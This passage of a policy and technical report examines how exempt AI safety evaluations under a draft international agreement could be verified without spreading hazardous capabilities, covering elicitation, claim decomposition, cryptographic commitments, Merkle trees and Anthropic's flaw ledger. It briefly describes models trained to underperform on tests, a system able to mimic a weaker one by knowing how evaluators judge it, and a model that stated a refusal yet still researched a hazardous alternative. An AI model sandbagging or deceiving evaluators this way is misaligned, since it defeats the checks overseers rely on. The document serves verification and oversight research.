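# Checking hazardous AI research claims without reproducing the dangerous capability

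## Why exempt AI safety research has to be checked

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can help somebody do serious harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. Evaluators give the system a series of tasks, then record and score its attempts. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with better prompting, software tools, or further training, so a careful evaluator tries all of these, a process called elicitation, before concluding that the model lacks the ability. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and some governments run them too, to help decide whether a model is fit for release and what safeguards it needs.

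Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to AI development, though no such agreement is in force. An agreement would probably have to allow evaluations, because without them nobody could tell how dangerous the permitted models were. An exempt evaluation is one that the agreement permits as safety research, although it restricts similar work. The evaluation would need the same chips, the same staff and much of the same technique as the restricted work, so other signatories would want to know that it took place as described. The most direct evidence would be a complete record of a model succeeding at something dangerous, which few signatories should hold.

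### The exemption in a draft agreement

A worked example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

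Their draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run beforehand, open its code and data to review, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10²⁴, the draft prohibits training. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model. A lower cap of 10²³ applies to post-training, which is any further training after a model's initial training, including for models that existed before the agreement began.

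Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they count operations instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. This is one reason the draft provides for evaluations. Article XIII lets the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to move the thresholds. For example, a new way of prompting might make an old model much better at a critical task, and only fresh testing would reveal it. Another reason is that one possible condition for lifting the halt is a record, built over years, of solving problems in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers can hardly build that record if safety research stops as well.

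The exemption is in one paragraph of Article IV, which says the technical body may authorise "specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations" and also mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can allow training above 10²⁴ operations under the body's supervision, or give a run between the two thresholds a presumption of approval. The United States and China, the first members of the governing Executive Council, can each veto a carve-out.

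A test may need permission to train a model because elicitation often involves both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), which the draft counts as training runs. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters (its internal numbers), so the training limits don't cover it. Much fine-tuning would also fall below the limits. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, so 10²² operations would let a developer fine-tune a model of 100 billion parameters on some 17 billion tokens, which is a lot for a test. The exemption would matter for larger projects, such as training a new model to see whether a hazard appears at a given scale.

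Article VIII, on research, contains no exemption for safety research, though it leaves application-specific work such as drug discovery free. It restricts work that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification, including better training methods for general-purpose systems, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. A Research Controls division sorts restricted research into controlled research, which may proceed under monitoring, and prohibited research, which may not proceed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up paper, calls the prohibited class "banned research".

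That omission could matter. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues extend the prohibition to advances in the algorithms used for post-training and for inference (running a finished model). A team that found a much better way to draw out a model's abilities during a permitted evaluation might have done banned research without meaning to. Article IX partly provides for such accidents by requiring each country to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries. It also proposes that the United States and China place auditors inside selected organisations, including those whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research, and an evaluation team would be an obvious candidate.

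### Two opposite worries

A laboratory might call banned work an evaluation. For example, it might say it is testing whether its model can do AI research unaided. The natural test is to let the model do AI research, and if the model succeeds, the laboratory keeps the model's discoveries. Elicitation raises the same problem, because training a model hard on the test tasks to find the limit of its ability also makes it better at them.

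A small budget does not show that the work is harmless either. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft agreement, covering the algorithmic innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Barnett found that developers had arrived at around half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or about 10²¹ operations in total. The draft's reporting duty begins at ten times that amount.

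A laboratory could also do only permitted work and lie about the outcome, reporting that a model failed when it had succeeded, so as to keep the model in use. (A weak test, or a sound one with a hidden purpose, is a further problem, and an authentic record may not expose it.)

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying restrictions on research and groups them by target. Eight concern covert projects and include whistleblowing, intelligence gathering and sting operations. Twelve apply to declared organisations that could plausibly do banned research, five to the use of declared chips, and three to keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. The list includes model evaluations, because an unexplained rise in a model's abilities would suggest that somebody had broken the rules.

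A laboratory that claims an exemption has already declared itself, so the mechanisms for declared organisations and declared chips are the most relevant to it. Auditors could work inside it full time, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The laboratory could register its plans before starting, or submit its findings for review before publication. It could keep records and produce some of them on request, which Scher considers easier to accept than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. An AI system could also read all the laboratory's code and report only apparent breaches, so that human inspectors wouldn't have to read the rest. The inspectors would need to be sure that the system had read the right code every time and that nobody had tricked it.

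Scher favours automated methods like this last one for declared organisations, with human review only when something looks wrong. These methods would help with an exempt evaluation, but the catalogue is mainly about detecting banned research. In an exempt evaluation the research is allowed, and the other parties also need to know whether the reported result is true, which a code review that finds no breach does not establish.

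If the laboratory fully discloses its prompts, its specially trained model and the model's answers, an inspector can check the claim thoroughly, but can also do whatever the model did. A correct answer to a question about making a virus spread more easily gives any reader instructions for doing it. Methods are also hard to contain because, as Scher observes, algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. The draft agreement forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data from a training site, which protects the files but doesn't stop inspectors from remembering what they saw.

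Under Article XIII of the draft, the technical body conducts its evaluations in its own facilities or in monitored data centres, and it may give the signatories a summary of the results. Signatories get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Article X, however, requires the same body to pass all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each can verify compliance for itself. Both rules have good reasons, but they are hard to reconcile when the information is a working method for causing mass harm, because Article X would routinely deliver that method to two rival governments.

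### Existing duties as of December 2026

AI companies have much lighter duties today. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised under a White House accord to hire external auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely instead on independent verification organisations. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have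 enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, discusses. All of these arrangements are domestic. An auditor hired by a company or an evaluator employed by its government may satisfy the public at home, but a rival state would have little reason to trust either.

### The laboratory, the inspector and the other parties

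The laboratory is the organisation whose claim is in question, together with any state that backs it. It wants others to believe its result so that it can keep its exemption and perhaps its model. It has reason to hide the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the test questions, the elicitation methods, ordinary trade secrets, and the dangerous output itself. Outsiders find it hard to tell which of this secrecy protects everyone and which protects only the laboratory, because a laboratory that never ran a test can give the same explanation as one that withholds the record for being too dangerous. A dishonest laboratory would also like to learn in advance what the inspector plans to examine.

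The inspector is whoever checks the claim for the other parties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models: ensuring that the test uses the correct model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and ensuring that the evaluation is effective. An inspector of an exempt evaluation faces all three. The inspector also has secrets to protect, such as which records to ask for and the intelligence behind a suspicion. It may not be safe to show the inspector the hazardous details, either. Under the draft agreement, the officials who approve an American training run include representatives of China, and vice versa.

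The other parties, the remaining signatories, want assurance that nobody is using safety research as cover to gain an advantage, and they may need to know that a danger exists so they can prepare for it. They will protect their own intelligence sources, and some of them might also want the dangerous method. They have to trust the inspector, who may be able to tell them only that the evidence was satisfactory and that they cannot see it. Sending their own expert would ease their doubt, but one more person would then know the method.

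Several partial checks provide more evidence than a bare assurance without requiring researchers to disclose the full record. Researchers can publish a commitment that fixes a result before anyone reveals it, use hardware that signs a statement of which program it ran, or give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without disclosing the secret behind it. A checker can also audit randomly chosen records or repeat the test in a sealed setting.

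## Deciding exactly what has to be proved

Suppose a laboratory tests one of its existing models on questions about hazardous biology. It reports 10,000 transcripts of about 2,000 tokens each, where each transcript is the full record of one attempt at one question. It says that 6,200 attempts (62%) were correct and that it did no training for the test. It wants the other signatories to believe all this without reading the transcripts.

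The example is fictional, but its scale is close to that of real tests. In April 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 322 questions of its Virology Capabilities Test at least ten times, for a total of at least 3,220 attempts. The model scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test.

If an inspector asks only whether the laboratory "did the evaluation as claimed", the laboratory can answer with evidence for whichever part is easiest to prove. The claim has at least six parts: the laboratory tested the model it named; it used the test it named; the run took place; the score is correct; the laboratory reported every run; and the test measured the ability in question. Any one of these can be false while the rest are true, and the evidence for each reveals different information.

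### The six parts of the claim

A model's name doesn't identify exactly which model produced the answers. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, notes that the model sold under a given name may change from one day to the next, and that no outsider can confirm that the system a laboratory tested is the one people use. Safeguards can also affect the results. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter off, and the same weights might have scored lower with the filter on. Somebody therefore has to compare the weights and code used in the test with those in use elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from the files and that reveal almost nothing about their contents. But the inspector has to trust whoever or whatever computed the fingerprint, and that person or machine needs access to the weights. If the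 laboratory has changed the model since the test, even trivially, the fingerprints won't match. Scher and Thiergart therefore also suggest a cryptographically secure history of changes, from which an inspector could learn how much the model has changed.

Two laboratories can also use the same name for different versions of a test. SecureBio reports 322 questions in its virology test, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 279 and uses only the 107 that need no images. OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to evaluate its o3 model, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations.

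The questions and answer key would show exactly which test was used, but some of them are dangerous to publish, and publishing any of them can spoil the test. Google DeepMind (2026) points out that people can trust the results only to an extent if the model has already seen the questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who wants a low score could train its model to underperform on those particular tasks. For its private tests, SecureBio withholds the solutions from AI companies and reports only overall scores. It also keeps a set of questions that it shares with nobody.

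The secrets may belong to different parties. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the evaluators never saw the weights and Google never saw the questions or the responses. Such arrangements are unusual. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect both sides poorly, especially evaluators.

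Whether the run took place is a separate question, since a laboratory could write transcripts by hand or have another model write them. Scher and Thiergart think an unverified self-report provides very little confidence. Records from the chips would help, and so would rerunning some of the questions to see whether the model does equally well. Both have to be compared with the transcripts, which would contain any working instructions.

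To check the score, a grader needs the transcripts, the answer key and the marking rules. Some tests accept only an exact match, but SecureBio marks the free-form answers in another of its tests, World Class Bio, against lists of what an answer must and must not contain. Experts can disagree about such answers, so McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how often their graders agreed. The score also depends on how refusals are counted. If 1,000 of the 3,800 unsuccessful attempts in the example were refusals, a laboratory that left them out would report 69% instead of 62% from the same transcripts. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90% of a test on dangerous human pathogens but beat GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer.

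A laboratory could also run the test five times and report the lowest score, or train the model on similar questions and report only its score from before that training. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that tried many variants of a model on general benchmarks to get a good result. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises a similar doubt about software flaws found by AI, because outsiders can't tell whether the reported successes are typical without knowing the rate of false alarms.

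Authentic transcripts can't settle this, because the question is whether any are missing. The inspector needs an account of everything the laboratory's chips did in the period, which exposes its commercial work and its elicitation attempts. In the accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors add up the uses they have confirmed and see whether enough capacity remains for a violation. This method detects large training runs much better than small tests. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model of 100 billion parameters would need only about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations for all 10,000 transcripts. That is 1/2,500 of the draft agreement's reporting threshold, and a second, hidden run of the same size would be too small to notice in the accounts of any large data centre. Light fine-tuning would be nearly as hard to detect, which makes the claim "we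 did no training" hard to check.

Even a complete and honest record doesn't show whether the test measured the ability that matters. For example, SecureBio's virology test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a high score is indirect evidence of weapons-related ability. An inspector would want to know what threat the laboratory had in mind, how human experts scored, and above all how the laboratory elicited the answers. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes sharing an outline of elicitation methods with trusted experts and keeping any special training data private. The forum acknowledges that many experts would rather publish the methods.

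McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave dangerous details out of public reports, show those details to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that party's statement. Rival states would first have to agree on that party.

### Repeat, rebuild and spread

Checking a claim can repeat the hazard by making an existing model produce dangerous output again, rebuild it by making a new copy of the dangerous model or method, or spread it by letting more people learn the dangerous knowledge. An inspector who reruns a test on a sealed machine and sees only the score repeats the hazard without spreading it, while one who reads the old transcripts spreads the hazard without running the model again.

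When the claim is a score on a hazardous biology test, the model already exists, so an inspector can check the score without rebuilding anything, by rerunning the questions or reading the transcripts. SecureBio's results suggest that even transcripts in which the model failed or refused may be unsafe to read. On one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks, because it went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. The 3,800 incorrect transcripts in the example could therefore also contain dangerous material.

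A software exploit, a program or input that uses a flaw to attack a system, is easier to check because it either works on a copy of the software or it doesn't. Running it repeats the attack, which is harmless if the copy is isolated, but everyone who handles the exploit can learn how it works. Anthropic accepts a similar risk with the flaws its models find in open-source software. It has engaged six security firms to reproduce them, and by 2 November 2026 the firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. Until Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, it publishes only a date and a hash for each finding, in a ledger that has 7,349 entries.

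Reproducing a flaw falls short of building a complete attack. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most concerned that its Claude Mythos Preview model could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then chain them together. Still, an exploit loses most of its value once users have installed a patch, and its finder can then reveal it, whereas there is no patch for a method that makes a biological virus spread more easily. Even for exploits, the wait may be long, since Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported.

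Rebuilding becomes a serious worry when a laboratory has deliberately trained a model to be dangerous. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained it to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at biology and hacking, to learn what a capable attacker could get out of it. They published the scores and an outline of the method, but not the trained weights. An outsider could check the scores only by getting access to those weights or training another such model.

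The hypothetical attacker could spend at least a million dollars on computing. The draft agreement caps post-training at 10²³ operations, which by its figures is about 27,000 hours on one H100 chip. A million dollars rents several times that, so a test on the attacker's scale would need the exemption.

### Why one success is enough and many failures are not

Wallace and colleagues found that even after this training, gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. Readers can accept that result as a limit on what attackers could achieve only if they believe the training was about as good as anyone could manage, but OpenAI withheld the details of the training.

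"The model can do X" means that some prompt, with some set of tools, gets the model to do X, so one genuine success proves it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) observes that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance. A working exploit is a good example of a genuine success. A correct answer to a test question is weaker evidence, because the model may have guessed. A random guess at which of four statements are true has a 1 in 16 chance of being right; with ten statements, the chance is 1 in 1,024. The inspector also has to know that the model produced the success and that no human supplied the hard part. The laboratory's 62% is a claim about an average, so one genuine transcript does little to support it.

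"The model cannot do X" means that it would fail with every prompt and every set of tools. No transcript can show this, and even 10,000 failed attempts don't rule out success with a different prompt or set of tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so a model that fails may still have the ability.

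*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of this in a mathematical model of testing, where a system's answers depend only on which inputs it can tell apart. A system that can tell apart every input its evaluator can, and more, can ignore the extra differences and answer exactly as a weaker system would, if it knows how the evaluator judges. A system that can't tell two inputs apart must answer both the same way, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will notice. Behavioural tests can therefore establish a minimum for a system's capability but not a maximum, unless the evaluator assumes the system is cooperating. Scher reaches the same practical conclusion, that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what an AI system can do.

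Evaluators still have to make decisions, so they accept weaker evidence. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say which scores, if any, would rule a capability out, and preferably to decide this before the test. In their example, a model that does worse than novices on a test much easier than real laboratory work probably lacks expert skill. This is sensible evidence if the model was trying and the elicitation was good, but an inspector can't assume either.

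A laboratory can also make a narrower claim, for example that it spent 500 hours on certain elicitation methods and never got a score above 20%. An inspector can check this claim because it describes events, but needs the methods in detail to judge how strong the evidence is. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a laboratory claims that a model lacks an ability, partly because the laboratory then has less to hide. The methods could still be dangerous, since somebody might use them on a stronger model.

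### What the score gives away

The number of correct answers in the example can be anything from 0 to 10,000, so the score reveals at most log₂(10,001), or about 13.3, bits of information, and less if people already expected something near 62%. A list of which attempts succeeded could reveal up to 10,000 bits and would show which questions the model can answer. The transcripts total 20 million tokens, roughly 15 million English words, and any transcript could contain working instructions. Ideally, a check would convince the inspector that the score is right and release nothing else.

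The number of bits a result reveals doesn't measure the harm it can do. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, but "yes, there is a way to do this" may greatly help someone deciding whether to look for it, as seems to have happened after Google proved a dangerous result without publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum generally favours publishing the main findings of an evaluation but makes an exception for a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat. A score of 62% reveals less than such a finding because it doesn't point to a particular method, though a thief could use it to choose which model to steal.

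If an inspector simply examined the evidence for each part of the claim, the laboratory and the test's owner would expose the following:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Secrets exposed | How the check could recreate the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory tested the model it named | Weights and code, for comparison with those in use | Weights | Rebuild, if the inspector receives a copy |
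| It used the test it named | Questions and answer key | Questions and answers | Spread |
| The run took place | Transcripts, with chip records or a rerun | Questions and the model's answers | Repeat, if the inspector reruns it; spread, if the inspector reads the transcripts |
| The score is correct | Transcripts, answer key and marking rules | Questions and answers | Spread |
| The laboratory left out no other runs and did no training | An account of all chip use | Elicitation method, unreported findings and unrelated commercial work | Spread |
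| The test measured the capability | Elicitation method, description of the threat and human scores | Elicitation method | Repeat or rebuild, if the inspector tries the method; spread |
| The bare result, without evidence | None | The finding itself | Spread, if it shows that a route exists |

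## Fixing results in advance with cryptographic commitments

The laboratory in the example can fix the contents of its 10,000 transcripts without showing them to anyone. It publishes a short string, called a commitment, that only those transcripts will match. If an inspector later sees one of the transcripts, the inspector can use the string to check whether the laboratory has altered it since publishing the commitment.

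### How a commitment works

The string comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-3-512, a US government standard, always produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Anyone with the file can quickly compute its string, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files with the same string.

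To commit to a record, the laboratory picks a long random number, the nonce, and publishes

c = H(nonce, record)

where H is the hash function. To open the commitment later, it hands over the record and the nonce, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give the two properties that a commitment needs. It must be hiding, which means that the string reveals nothing about the record, and binding, which means that nobody can open it to a different record.

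Binding fails if the laboratory can find two records with the same hash before it publishes, because it could then reveal whichever one suited it. For a hash of n bits, the search takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, so a 256-bit hash would take about 2^128, far more than any computer could make. Binding can also fail if a program joins the nonce to the record without marking where the nonce ends. A nonce ending in 41 followed by a score of 6200 gives the same characters as a nonce ending in 416 followed by a score of 200. Making every nonce the same length removes the ambiguity.

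The nonce keeps the score hidden. If the laboratory published a hash of its score alone, anyone with a laptop could hash all 10,001 possible scores and find the match in under a second. A nonce of four random digits would raise the number of combinations to about 100 million, which the laptop could still try in minutes. With a nonce of 256 random bits, there are about 10⁷⁷ nonces to try for every possible score.

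### The hashed title of November 2026

A longer text is no safer if people can guess it. In late November 2026, rumours spread online that AI companies had found a way to break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Pearl (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* that the rumours concerned a fast method for factoring large numbers, and that 21 prominent cryptographers formed a group to coordinate the response to any emergency.

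Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers briefed on an unreleased Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then recovered the title by using two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026). The title is sixteen words long and begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices".

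The models could have listed plausible titles without the hash, but DeBono needed it to confirm which one was right. If Hoskinson had included a long nonce, the correct title alone would not have matched. A hash of the whole paper would also have been much harder to attack, since nobody could have guessed every word.

The title gave away the main finding. The paper describes how a quantum computer could solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) much faster than cryptographers had expected, and some new encryption standards rely on those problems being hard. The leak did little harm. Aaronson explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and would be impractically slow even on a large one. Anthropic released four papers on the subject on 30 November, and he did not understand why it hadn't released the paper when the rumours began. Leaking a title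 that described a way to make a virus more contagious would have been much worse.

The rumours may have had another source too. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models had found weaknesses in internet cryptography, which the companies consider no immediate threat (Chowdhary, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic*). The companies told the US government and are withholding the details (Ferris, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto*), so outsiders can't tell whether these were the rumoured flaws.

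Even with a good nonce, a label beside the hash can reveal the secret. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes fixing a flaw in a web programming library and seeing strangers probe for that flaw minutes after the proposed fix became public. Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of it. A laboratory would be safer labelling a commitment with a plan number and a date than with a description of what its model achieved.

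### From the test plan to the published root

For the biology test in the example, the laboratory, the test's owner and the inspector would go through these steps:

1. The laboratory registers a test plan with the inspector. The plan names the test and sets the number of attempts, the elicitation methods, the marking rules and the treatment of refusals. If the plan is itself sensitive, the laboratory registers a commitment to it.
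2. The laboratory commits to the model, including any instructions, tools, filters and settings that affect its answers.
3. The test's owner commits to the questions and answer key, and only then gives the laboratory the questions.
4. The laboratory runs the test.
5. It commits to every transcript, combines the commitments into a single string, and publishes that string with a timestamp.
6. Later, it opens whatever the inspector is allowed to see.

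Registration has precedents in medicine, where ethics boards review research on human subjects and the US Food and Drug Administration reviews plans for clinical trials. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations and to leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses. If banned research happens anyway, either the reviewers misjudged the plan or the laboratory evaded registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation. For an exempt evaluation, a registered plan also stops the laboratory from changing the rules, such as how refusals count, after seeing the results.

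The laboratory has to commit to the model before it sees the questions because it could otherwise train the model on the answers, or train it to get them wrong. It could also test twenty versions and then claim it had meant to test the one with the most convenient score. The owner of the questions commits to them for a similar reason, since someone who had already studied the model could pick questions to suit a desired result. Committing to the model first does not help much if the laboratory wrote the test itself, but the inspector could then add some new questions after the laboratory has committed.

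These steps don't prove that the committed model produced the transcripts. A laboratory could commit to one model and run another. An inspector would need other evidence to rule that out, such as a signed record from the hardware.

In step 5, a Merkle tree lets the laboratory publish one commitment instead of 10,000. The laboratory first commits to each transcript with a separate nonce, which gives 10,000 strings. It hashes these in pairs to get 5,000 strings, hashes those in pairs to get 2,500, and continues until a single string, the root, remains after 14 rounds. Altering any transcript would change its commitment and every hash above it, including the root.

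To open one transcript, the laboratory hands over the transcript, its nonce, and the neighbouring hash from each of the 14 rounds. The inspector uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one. With 256-bit hashes, the neighbouring hashes take up only 448 bytes, and the other 9,999 transcripts stay hidden. An inspector can therefore open a random sample of the records. Each transcript needs its own nonce because the inspector sees the hashes of some neighbouring transcripts and could otherwise use them to test guesses about short or predictable ones.

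The plan should also fix each transcript's place in the tree, for example by question and attempt number. Otherwise the laboratory could include two versions of the same attempt and open the better one.

Someone other than the laboratory has to date the root. A trusted company can sign the root together with the time. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft technical standard, describes recording the hash in Bitcoin's public ledger, which no single authority controls. More simply, the laboratory could send the root to all the signatories to an agreement, and each could record when it arrived. A timestamp shows only that the transcripts existed by that date, and they could be much older. But if the laboratory first saw the questions on Monday and published the root on Friday, it must have produced any transcripts that answer those questions between those two days.

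### Published hashes of software flaws

Anthropic has used commitments for software flaws that it cannot safely describe. On 7 April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published 15 hashes of reports and working exploits in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The hashed documents cover, among other things, two attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and three flaws in cryptography libraries. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. On 17 July, 101 days after publication, the post still showed only the hashes, though the deadlines may not have passed.

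Anthropic opened its much larger ledger on 22 May, when it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hashed record includes the project's name, the type and location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, and a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic arranges these fields in a fixed order with no spaces between them, because a stray space would change the hash and make an honest record look false.

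Anthropic does not list a nonce among the fields. This is probably safe in most cases, because an outsider would have to guess a long technical description word for word. But someone who had most of a record could use the hash to test guesses about the rest, and a random field would be easy to add.

Each ledger entry starts with a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the discovery date and severity ratings once it has reported the flaw to the maintainers, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the period for private repair ends. By 2 November the ledger included about 90 public records from CVE, the main international catalogue of software flaws, out of 230 that Anthropic's findings had received. One of these flaws, in the encryption library wolfSSL, allowed an attacker to forge security certificates for any host. Anyone can check a revealed finding that remains published by downloading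 the original record, hashing it and comparing the result with the hash in the ledger.

Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck, has found problems with how Anthropic keeps the ledger. In June, Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted 27 fixed flaws on display and 10 others that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being revealed. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, both times in bulk, so the disclosure dates it listed did not match the days on which the flaws appeared. The dashboard reported 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed 202.

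The commitments' dates are also weak evidence. Anthropic takes them from its own records and acknowledges that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can prove that an entry existed in June only with a copy of the page that somebody else saved that month.

### Several commitments, one convenient record

A commitment proves that a record existed by a certain date, but not that the record is true. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their hashes could be empty. The laboratory in the example could commit to 10,000 false transcripts, but it would have to settle every detail of the lie before it knew which transcripts the inspector would ask for or what a whistleblower might say, and it couldn't change the story afterwards.

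A commitment also does not prove that the laboratory committed to only one record. A laboratory could publish 10,001 commitments, one for each possible score, and later open whichever it liked. It could also commit to the transcripts of several runs and open the set with the lowest score. In either case, the inspector would find nothing wrong with the opened commitment.

The remedy is to make every commitment visible and require the laboratory to account for all of them. The inspector could keep a numbered public register from which nobody can delete entries, accept only one root for each registered test plan, and treat a root that the laboratory refuses to open as evidence against it. Scher mentions a related idea, a cryptographically signed ledger of a laboratory's code that inspectors could audit later.

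Anthropic's ledger follows part of this remedy. Anthropic never removes a hash, and it marks entries it has withdrawn or found to be duplicates. In September Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736, more than the number of fixed flaws. Anthropic may withdraw an entry for an innocent reason, for example because the flaw was already known or because an edit to the record gave it a new hash. But when Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and the date, and has to take the explanation on trust. Under an agreement, the inspector would need the right to open withdrawn records as well. Even then, the register would not reveal a run for which the laboratory had never published a commitment.

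### Records that nobody may ever publish

Anthropic can reveal the contents of its commitments after users install patches, but a method for making a virus more dangerous may never be safe to publish. A commitment whose contents nobody ever examines proves very little, because the laboratory could have published a string of random characters with no transcripts behind it.

The laboratory could open only part of each record if it committed separately to the question number, the mark, whether the model refused, and the text of the answer, and put all of these commitments in the tree. It could then open the 10,000 marks and keep the text hidden. Anyone could add up the marks and confirm the total of 6,200, but they couldn't check that the marks were right. They would also learn which questions the model could answer.

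To check the marks themselves, somebody has to examine the hidden transcripts or get a proof about them. A trusted inspector could read a few in private, or the laboratory could give a zero-knowledge proof that the committed transcripts earn the claimed score. Both methods need the commitment, because without it the laboratory could prepare a different set of transcripts for each check.

The commitment has to hide the record for as long as the record is dangerous, which may be decades. A laboratory can arrange this by using a nonce much longer than the hash. Almost any record would then match the published string with some nonce, so even unlimited computing power could not single out the true one. But a commitment that hides the record this well cannot also be binding against unlimited computing power, so the laboratory may have to renew it. Before the old hash function becomes weak, the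 laboratory commits to the same records again with a stronger one, and the inspector confirms that the records have not changed. The lattice papers do not concern hash functions, but AI models are now finding new attacks on cryptography, so it would be wise for an agreement to schedule these renewals in advance.

Publishing the root does not recreate the hazard or spread a dangerous method. The risk comes from keeping the transcripts, which is necessary because a commitment is useful only while somebody still holds the record and the nonce. Thieves could steal 10,000 stored answers about hazardous biology, but if the laboratory deleted them, nobody could check the claim again. An agreement could therefore set a deadline for the inspector to finish checking, after which the laboratory would destroy the transcripts.

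## Running the evaluation on hardware that reports what it ran

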